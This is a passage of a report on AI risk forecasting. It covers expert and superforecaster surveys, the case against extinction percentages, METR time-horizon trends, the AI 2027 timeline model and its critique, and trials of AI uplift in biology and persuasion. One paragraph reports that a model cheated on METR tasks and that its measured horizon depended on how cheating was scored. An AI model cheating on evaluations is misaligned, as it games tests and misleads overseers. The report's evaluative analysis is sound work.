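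The disagreement shrank when the institute asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics put the probability at 30 percent and the concerned group put it at 40. When a politician hears that experts disagree about AI by a factor of 200, that figure mainly reflects forecasts for this century and the narrowest definition of disaster. Sceptics had also said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The break-in at Hugging Face was roughly that kind of demonstration, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

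### The 2026 panel and its definitions

Since June 2025 the institute has also run a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. A spring 2026 survey asked about artificial general intelligence and gave an unusually precise definition. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters'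 is 2047.

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the condition attached to the forecast. An expert who held exactly the median views would see an 80 percent chance that the condition is met and, if it is, a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050, which gives an overall chance of 40 percent. For 2065, the experts gave 75 percent on the same condition, or 60 percent overall. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent somewhere in the late 2050s.

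The panel's definition is demanding, but it leaves out physical work, which AI Impacts' question about tasks includes, and it allows machines to cost more than people. Given those two differences, one would expect a date earlier than AI Impacts' 2042, but the panel gave a later one. The panel's definition requires the system to be on sale and recognised by a majority, whereas AI Impacts asked only what would be feasible. The two surveys also asked different people, so the difference between their dates is not evidence that anyone's expectations have changed.

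For an earlier question, panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what share of the panel would choose each as the best match for 2030. On average, they predicted that 23 percent would choose rapid progress, which the institute first mistakenly published as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* compares this to treating a candidate's predicted 55 percent of the vote as a 55 percent chance of winning. The institute corrected its report.

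The panel's survey of May and June 2026 used such scenarios to bring out assumptions about the speed of AI progress. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median for 2100 as 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Two experts who quote 2 and 10 percent could therefore agree about the danger and disagree only about the speed of progress. But the fivefold difference doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth, because a world with slow progress may differ in other ways. For example, a war might have cut off the supply of chips.

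The same survey asked about much smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause 100 billion dollars of damage, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031, which implies about a 16 percent chance by that date. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as over a million deaths or over 100 billion dollars in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 85 percent. The two results are consistent only if the 18 catastrophes would nearly always occur together, or if the second study included losses that would not count as a single AI-driven event in the first. Anyone who quotes one result should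 be able to explain why it differs so much from the other.

### Forecasts by AI systems

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, new in 2026, uses AI systems to make its forecasts. Tim Harford described the project in the *Financial Times* in September, and it involves Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the original research on superforecasters. The systems estimate how likely AI is to cause harms ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. They put the probability of the largest harm at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050, compared with 8.5 percent by 2050 for a catastrophe of that size from any cause.

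Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. They answer in minutes, while a team of superforecasters takes weeks. About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which a government needs answered to know what a law would change. A good record on elections is also only indirect evidence of how well these systems can forecast disasters that have never happened.

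### The case against extinction percentages

In October 2026 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reissued their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. By then a researcher at Anthropic had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 percent, and the figure had been widely repeated. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on percentages for existential risk, not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's panel. They argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for existential risk.

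A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting past cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that insurers' estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers they count. People estimating the risk of human extinction from AI have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, but we can't learn from these cases whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or would lose control of it. A forecaster can also rely on theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact because the system is purely physical, but nobody has equations for how companies, governments and future machines will behave.

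That leaves personal judgement, which could still deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record. Superforecasters built their records on questions that resolved within about two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions has so far shown no relation to views on long-term risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, to act legitimately, a democratic government must give people reasons for restricting their freedom. A ban on releasing AI models openly would burden companies and researchers who may reasonably reject a number that nobody can explain, even if the number is right.

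The philosopher Carissa Véliz writes in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She cites one group's 30.5 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. But the first figure is for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 and the second is for extinction by 2100, so some of the difference comes from the questions. The gap between 0.38 and 3 percent within a single tournament is better evidence for her view.

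The objection about reference classes is strong, and it matches what separated the sceptics from the concerned. It applies equally to reassuring estimates, because nobody has a reference class for 0.38 percent, or for the "practically zero" that a minister assumes when leaving AI out of the budget.

### Choosing without a number

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to spend on it. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 billion dollars and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost 1 trillion. If money is all that counts, it is worth buying when the chance of disaster is above 0.2 percent, because half of 0.2 percent of a trillion is a billion. Turning it down means acting as though the chance were lower, or as though the safeguard wouldn't work. Two advisers who put the chance at 0.38 and 3 percent would both recommend buying it at that price, but if it cost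 10 billion dollars, the threshold would rise to 2 percent and they would give opposite advice.

This answers part of the objection. The official needs to know only whether the risk is above or below a threshold, which is easier than knowing the risk itself. But the claim that the safeguard would halve the risk may be as much of a guess as the risk estimate. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that a 20 percent forecast is little help in judging whether any particular action would change that figure. And Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the arithmetic and still say that people burdened by the safeguard deserve a better reason than a guess.

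Leaving out numbers also causes problems, because words alone can be vague. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". They had agreed on the phrase, but when Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Harford makes the same point with a prophet who warns that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis, without defining a crisis or giving a deadline. A forecaster who says 10 percent by 2035 at least gives critics a specific probability and date to question.

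The most promising reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is to accept much of their argument and forecast harms that people can count. The panel's experts expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly 21 billion dollars in 2025 to 25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and 31 billion if it is rapid. Anyone can check these figures in 2027. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way. A forecaster who says 3 percent expects three disasters in 100 comparable cases, and one who says 0.38 percent expects fewer than one, so it would take a long series of cases to show who is right, and human extinction can happen only once. Forecasts of accidents that kill 50 people may eventually provide a long enough series. Using them to judge extinction forecasts would assume that skill at predicting small accidents carries over to the largest ones, and the tournament's results so far don't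 support that assumption.

Harms short of extinction also matter in themselves. A Breakthrough Journal essay skeptical of extinction percentages recommends that analysts examine each pathway to catastrophe and the assumptions behind it. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few working warheads. Such a war could still kill billions, but an extinction percentage would not count it.

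### Questions for anyone who offers a percentage

Policymakers can ask these questions without training in statistics, and the questions apply equally to someone who says the risk is one in a million.

1. What exactly would have to happen? "Doom" can mean that everybody dies, that a tenth of humanity dies, or that people survive without power over their future.
2. By when? *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as putting the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, without a date in the cited statement.
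3. On what condition? The same article reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. He would also have to say how likely that assumption is.
4. Whose number is it? It could be one person's belief, a median, a mean or a predicted share of votes, and the people behind it may have volunteered because they were worried.
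5. Which past cases did you start from, and why those? A forecaster who can't name any is relying on a chain of argument, and should set out its steps.
6. What could happen in the next two years that would double your number, and what would halve it? If nothing could, more evidence won't help either side.
7. Which of your earlier forecasts on similar questions has somebody scored, and how far ahead did they look?
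8. How much would the measure you recommend change the number, and would you still recommend it if the number were ten times lower?

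## Trend extrapolations and the assumptions that set their dates

Some forecasters plot measurements of an AI ability over time, extend the line, and read off the date when it reaches a level that worries them. They choose what to measure, which years to include, what shape of line to draw and where to set the level. Some of these choices can move the date by years, even though it looks more objective than an answer to a survey.

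Many recent forecasts of this kind use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, and the AI system may finish much sooner. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that a 16-hour horizon does not mean that the system can work alone for 16 hours.

### From timed tasks to a doubling time

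The current version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR times people as they do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has succeeded at a task, a researcher estimates its length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more.

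An AI system then attempts each task, usually about eight times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and METR fits h and β to the system's results. The success rate is one half for a task of length h, so h is the 50 percent horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and about a tenth of h if β is 0.6.

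The two bars can therefore give very different impressions of the same system. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent, and the 80 percent figure is about the same as for older models. The right bar depends on the harm. For a criminal who can try again after a failure, 50 percent may be enough, but a bank that lets an agent maintain its payment system needs far more than 80 percent.

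Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. On a scale where each step up is a doubling, the points lie close to a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

### Choices that move the horizon

When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and that of GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. *How to game the METR plot* complains that the best models of 2025 had horizons of 1 to 4 hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. (The Decoder wrongly reports that the whole test had 14.)

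Horizon estimates also depend on how the curve is fitted. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a mistaken penalty on steep curves, which raised the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut recent estimates by up to 20 percent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a few failures on very short tasks can still flatten a strong model's whole curve and raise its 50 percent horizon, because the formula implies that such a model will almost never fail those tasks. When METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

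Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few tasks in AI research. About one in five of the human timings is also off by more than a factor of three. METR estimates that correcting for this would lower the horizons of leading models by around 30 percent, but it cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

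These corrections hardly change the forecast date. Halving the starting horizon delays it by one doubling, which is about three months at the fastest rate METR reports. The choice of start year for the trend matters much more. METR's doubling time is 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Anyone who uses the 89-day figure assumes that the recent speed-up is permanent. It may be, but METR acknowledged in its original 2025 paper that training models to act as agents could have given a one-time boost.

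The rule for scoring cheating can matter even more. In June 2026 METR's time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model had cheated. The horizon is lowest when those attempts count as failures and highest when they count as successes. The highest figure is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, so at 89 days per doubling, the choice of rule can move a forecast date by more than 13 months. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable because the system has not done the task. But someone forecasting break-ins should read those attempts closely, because getting around a restriction may be the ability that matters.

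### From 16 hours to a working month

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will complete tasks that take a person one working month, or 167 hours. METR's reading for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, was at least 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the milestone is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings, away. At the 80 percent success threshold, the starting point is 3.1 hours and the milestone is 5.8 doublings away. The table counts from 1 April 2026.

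| Doubling time | Trend since | At 50 percent | At 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2024 | About 300 days, January 2027 | About 510 days, August 2027 |
| 131 days | 2023 | About 440 days, June 2027 | About 750 days, April 2028 |
| 196 days | 2019 | About 665 days, January 2028 | About 1,130 days, May 2029 |

So one organisation's measurements support dates more than two years apart. The last column also assumes that 80 percent horizons double as fast as 50 percent ones, although METR calculated these doubling times for the 50 percent bar. Each row is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the middle doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which alone spreads the 50 percent date over half a year. Defining "a month" as 730 clock hours instead of 167 working hours adds another two doublings.

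A more basic problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. The whole calculation is therefore outside the range that the tasks can reliably measure, and if AI did reach a working month in January 2027, they could not confirm it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve most of them.

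Completing a working month of tidy software tasks is also not in itself a harm. In the outage forecast, this milestone would support only the first step, that an agent is able to disable the system. Ability on tests can also be far from effects at work. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools are much better now, but the gap between test performance and effects at work still needs to be measured separately.

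### The model behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast built on this trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, supplied the main estimates for a timeline model that supports the 2027 date.

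The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist who worked through the model's code. titotal defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods works as follows.

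1. Start from an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes in 2025.
2. Decide what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. Lifland chose 10 years, to allow for the limits of METR's tasks.
3. Choose a growth curve. Each forecaster gave about 40 percent weight to a steady doubling every 4.5 months, and about 40 percent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.
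4. Add a few months for the system to become cheap enough.
5. Shorten the result, because AI will help researchers to improve AI.

A computer repeats this many times with values drawn at random from the forecasters' ranges.

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, a difference of 6.3 doublings. With steady doubling, that takes 28 months. On the accelerating curve, and before step 5, it takes less than 8. Each doubling on that curve takes 10% less time than the last (4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65), so the total never exceeds 45 months, and the curve reaches an infinite time horizon within four years wherever it starts. A Reddit user whom titotal credits changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. This adds 36 doublings, which would take 13 years at the steady rate, but the model's most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026.

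The forecast therefore depended heavily on the choice of this curve, and the evidence for it was thin. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one hour to one week. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far more worked examples of short jobs than of year-long ones. Neither side had measurements. Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. If so, release dates make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland and Jurkovic agreed to drop the argument.

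titotal also ran the model backwards, a check that works on any trend model. Step 5 implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up research by 3 to 30 percent.

To show how little the data constrain the answer, titotal drew six curves that somebody could defend. He endorses none of them.

| Assumption about growth | Superhuman coder at 1.5 months | At 10 years |
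|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The accelerating curve from *AI 2027*, with Jurkovic's values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast rate of 2024 and 2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently, as in the whole record | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run rate continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

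Some of these curves fit the record better than others, and the first ignores the record's early years. But the fourth curve and a refitted version of the accelerating one match METR's 11 points almost equally well, even though by 2030 one gives a horizon of a few months and the other an infinite horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later reanalysis, makes the same point.

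### The authors' reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model's typical output. They still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they called their model the least bad one available.

The main disagreement was about what to do when the data are insufficient. The model's second and preferred method begins with the date when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, using a guessed ceiling. titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, and the fit implied that AI had almost reached its limit. Lifland and Kokotajlo objected that known solutions already scored twice as high as that limit. titotal did not believe the result either, but had wanted to show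 that nobody can find the top of an S-curve from its lower half. Both sides therefore agree that the data do not determine the ceiling. Lifland thinks a forecaster should then use judgement, while titotal thinks the forecaster should stop presenting the result as a calculation.

Judgement is reasonable here if readers can see where it enters. They could not easily see that in this case, because the simulation used dates that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered themselves, not the fitted curve. Lifland said the curve had "informed" those dates.

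Publishing the code made it possible to find this out, and it also lets readers switch an assumption off. *The practical value of flawed models* had done so before titotal's critique appeared, by setting the chance of accelerating growth to about zero. Lifland replied that this change significantly lowers the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, but that the chance stays above 10 percent if one accepts the rest of the model. A policymaker can use that number to see how much of the alarm depends on the disputed curve.

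### The most likely year and the median

Lifland's revised 2025 model put the median arrival of a superhuman coder at 2029 with one method and 2030 with the other, but still gave a roughly 25 to 40 percent chance that one would arrive by the end of 2027. The scenario's authors considered 2027 plausible, but according to titotal it was nobody's median. Many readers had taken it as the date the authors expected.

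The most likely year and the median differ whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 15 percent to 2027, 12 to 2028, 10 to 2029, 8 to 2030 and 5 to 2031, and spreads the remaining 50 percent over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but it has an 85 percent chance of being wrong, and the median is the end of 2031. The most likely year can also hide the effect of an assumption. When titotal removed step 5 from Lifland's preferred method, the most likely year stayed the same and the median moved four years later.

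Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's date moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, though he had already reached 2028 by the time he answered titotal. They think the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice, because forecast dates in general have moved so much closer over five years. That is true for a government deciding whether to prepare at all, but one deciding what to do first may need those three years to pass a law and staff an inspectorate. The dates are also directly comparable only if they refer to the same milestone, and the model that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in December 2025 uses a more advanced one, AI that at least equals the best human experts at virtually all mental work.

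### Planning without trusting the date

In a review that RAND published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of the evidence behind forecasts of general AI. They give a "high" rating to growth in computing power and investment and to the general shift towards earlier dates, but a "low" rating to specific dates. The ratings are the judgement of a small team that did not search the literature systematically, and language models drafted most of the review's text. The low rating for dates nevertheless agrees with what happened when titotal changed one curve.

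Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios. Governments would prepare for early general AI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Some measures, such as hiring technical staff and building the capacity to test models, are useful whether general AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Others make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety rules if it comes early or a wait-and-see policy on jobs if it comes late. A government that adopts one of these should state which timeline it depends on.

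For the second group the review recommends triggers, which are signposts that would make a government reconsider. Examples are AI completing software projects of several weeks without help and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. But the review warns against trip wires that set off a response automatically, because people will dispute what an event means and the right response will depend on circumstances. This advice is consistent if a trigger obliges officials to reconsider a policy but leaves them free to keep it.

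Both example triggers are hard to observe, however. Two working weeks are 80 hours, and METR's longest task takes under 30, so checking the first trigger requires someone to write and time much longer tasks. The AI companies hold the figures for the second. A government that adopts either trigger should pay for the measurement at the same time.

### What a timeline has to state

A reader can check or reuse a timeline if it includes five things. The table lists them for the working-month forecast and for Amodei's September 2026 warning about a swarm of agents.

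| Element | Working-month forecast | Amodei's warning, as quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | A software task that takes a skilled person 167 hours | Taking over the entire internet with a botnet |
| Success bar | Half of all attempts, with cheating counted as failure | None |
| Data window | METR's horizons for models released since 2023 | None |
| Conditions | The doubling time stays at 131 days, so money and chips keep coming and no law intervenes | The swarm is more capable than the one in July |
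| Spread | June 2027, or January 2027 to January 2028 with METR's other doubling times | 6 to 12 months, without a probability |

The warning could still be true despite the gaps in the last column, but an official should ask Amodei about them before acting on it. Officials should also be careful with the spread in the middle column, because it covers only three doubling times and leaves out the chance that the trend breaks.

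Someone who expects progress to stall should provide the same five entries. The 10-hour ceiling in titotal's sixth curve is arbitrary, as he says himself, and past data cannot show where a real ceiling would be. A minister who counts on a plateau should therefore state the horizon at which they expect it and the measurement that would prove them wrong.

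## Controlled experiments on whether AI makes a harm more likely

Time horizons measure what an AI system does by itself. Many forecasts of harm concern a person using the system, such as a criminal who could not produce a dangerous virus without help. Whether AI makes that harm more likely depends partly on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the system than with the tools they had before. Researchers can measure uplift by experiment.

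### Why a high score is not uplift

In a randomised controlled trial of an AI system, researchers split a group of people at random, give one half AI and the internet and the other half only the internet, and compare how many in each half succeed. Clever, patient or experienced people are equally likely to end up in either half, so a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the AI. If people chose for themselves, the keenest might all choose the AI, and researchers couldn't tell whether a difference came from the AI or from keenness.

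A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for the model alone, has no control group. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets AI agents tasks that combine biology with software, and leading models match or exceed human experts on it. Someone who concludes from these results that a beginner with such a model could work like an expert assumes that the beginner would ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and have the manual skill to follow the right ones. They also assume that the beginner could not have found the same help online.

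In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One of the researchers behind the largest trial recalls in a post for METR (2026) that nobody knew how much this ability would help a novice in a laboratory.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other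 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The study's preregistered main endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). With only nine successes, chance strongly affects the comparison, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead.

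The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and a separate panel of experts and superforecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. The actual rates were much lower, which reduced the trial's power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. As a result, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

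The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80 and 62 percent, a significant difference. This result deserves caution because comparing two equal groups on four independent tasks will produce at least one statistically significant difference by chance about 19 percent of the time, using the usual 5 percent threshold. Leaving out people who dropped out also weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

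Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it easier to mistake luck for a pattern. But the AI group got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, which suggests that the models helped somewhat.

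### Reading a null result

A null result means that the experimenters found no statistically significant difference. Concluding from it that "AI does not help novices make viruses" mistakes a failure to detect a difference for proof that there is none. The claim that "AI makes novices 1.4 times as successful" is no better supported, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. A better approach is to decide how large an effect would change the policy, then check whether the interval excludes it. This trial offers some reassurance to an official who would act only if AI made success ten times as likely. But an official who would act on a doubling has learned little, because the interval includes 2.

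The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the completion rate. METR reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after the result, which was a reasonable response to evidence about mid-2025 models and beginners.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. One core task began with choices that people could make at a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly and 12 of them went on to succeed, a rate of 21 percent, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41 percent, and the models' bad advice partly caused the failures. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

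This reanalysis weakens the claim that the need for hands-on skill will protect us regardless of the model. It does not show that novices with a 2026 model would succeed, because nobody in the study had the better advice that such a model can give. The 29 may also have been more careful than the other participants, who would then have done worse at the bench even if they had made the right choices.

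The participants were also all novices. The same model might help a trained biologist more, because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, or less, because it might add little to what they already know. The trial left out difficult parts of the real project, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one piece of work. The 5 percent is therefore not the chance that a novice with AI could make a virus. The effect of AI could be larger outside the trial as well as smaller, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and a determined attacker might learn to use them better.

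Even a large uplift would not raise the risk of an epidemic by the same factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it makes sense because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

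### The same generation of models at a desk

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI models from the same generation were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores, although those experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' ability.

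The two studies are compatible because they used different endpoints. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, compares them and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. Zhang and colleagues' study was much smaller, and ten of its participants alternated between having AI and not having it in a fixed order. A ratio such as 4.16 also doesn't show the starting level. If the internet group got 5 percent of answers right, the AI group would get about 21 percent right and would still get most of them wrong.

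### Earlier trials, and the missing one

The first well-known trials measured written plans. In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published an exercise in which 36 people, from novices to experts, planned a hypothetical biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Plans made with a model did not differ significantly in quality from those made without one. Participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the trial tested the models and their safeguards together.

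In the same month, OpenAI published a trial with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students, using a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. AI raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. If AI does help experts more, a trial that includes only novices will miss the people it helps most.

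Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), from a Brazilian news site, describes two tests by Anthropic. In 2024 the company found no evidence that its Claude model helped people with basic laboratory procedures. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer important errors than those who had only the internet.

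Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports another planning test, in which biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with the internet alone. The graders judged none of the plans fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own model, and only 33 people took part.

Nobody has yet published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. The September review still relies on the 2025 trial for physical work, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues described trials with newer models as still to be done. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. According to METR, the 2025 trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The METR post proposes a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmark tests can be trusted. That schedule would work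 for models whose safeguards the developer can tighten after release, but a model that anyone can download can't be recalled if a trial finds that it makes harm more likely.

### A clear effect that is not yet a harm

Experiments on persuasion have the opposite problem. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Its controlled experiments used 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found effects too large to be due to chance.

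In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions, raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to that group, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who received coaching were still less persuasive than AI. However, when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. AI seems to be more persuasive because it makes more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

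In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

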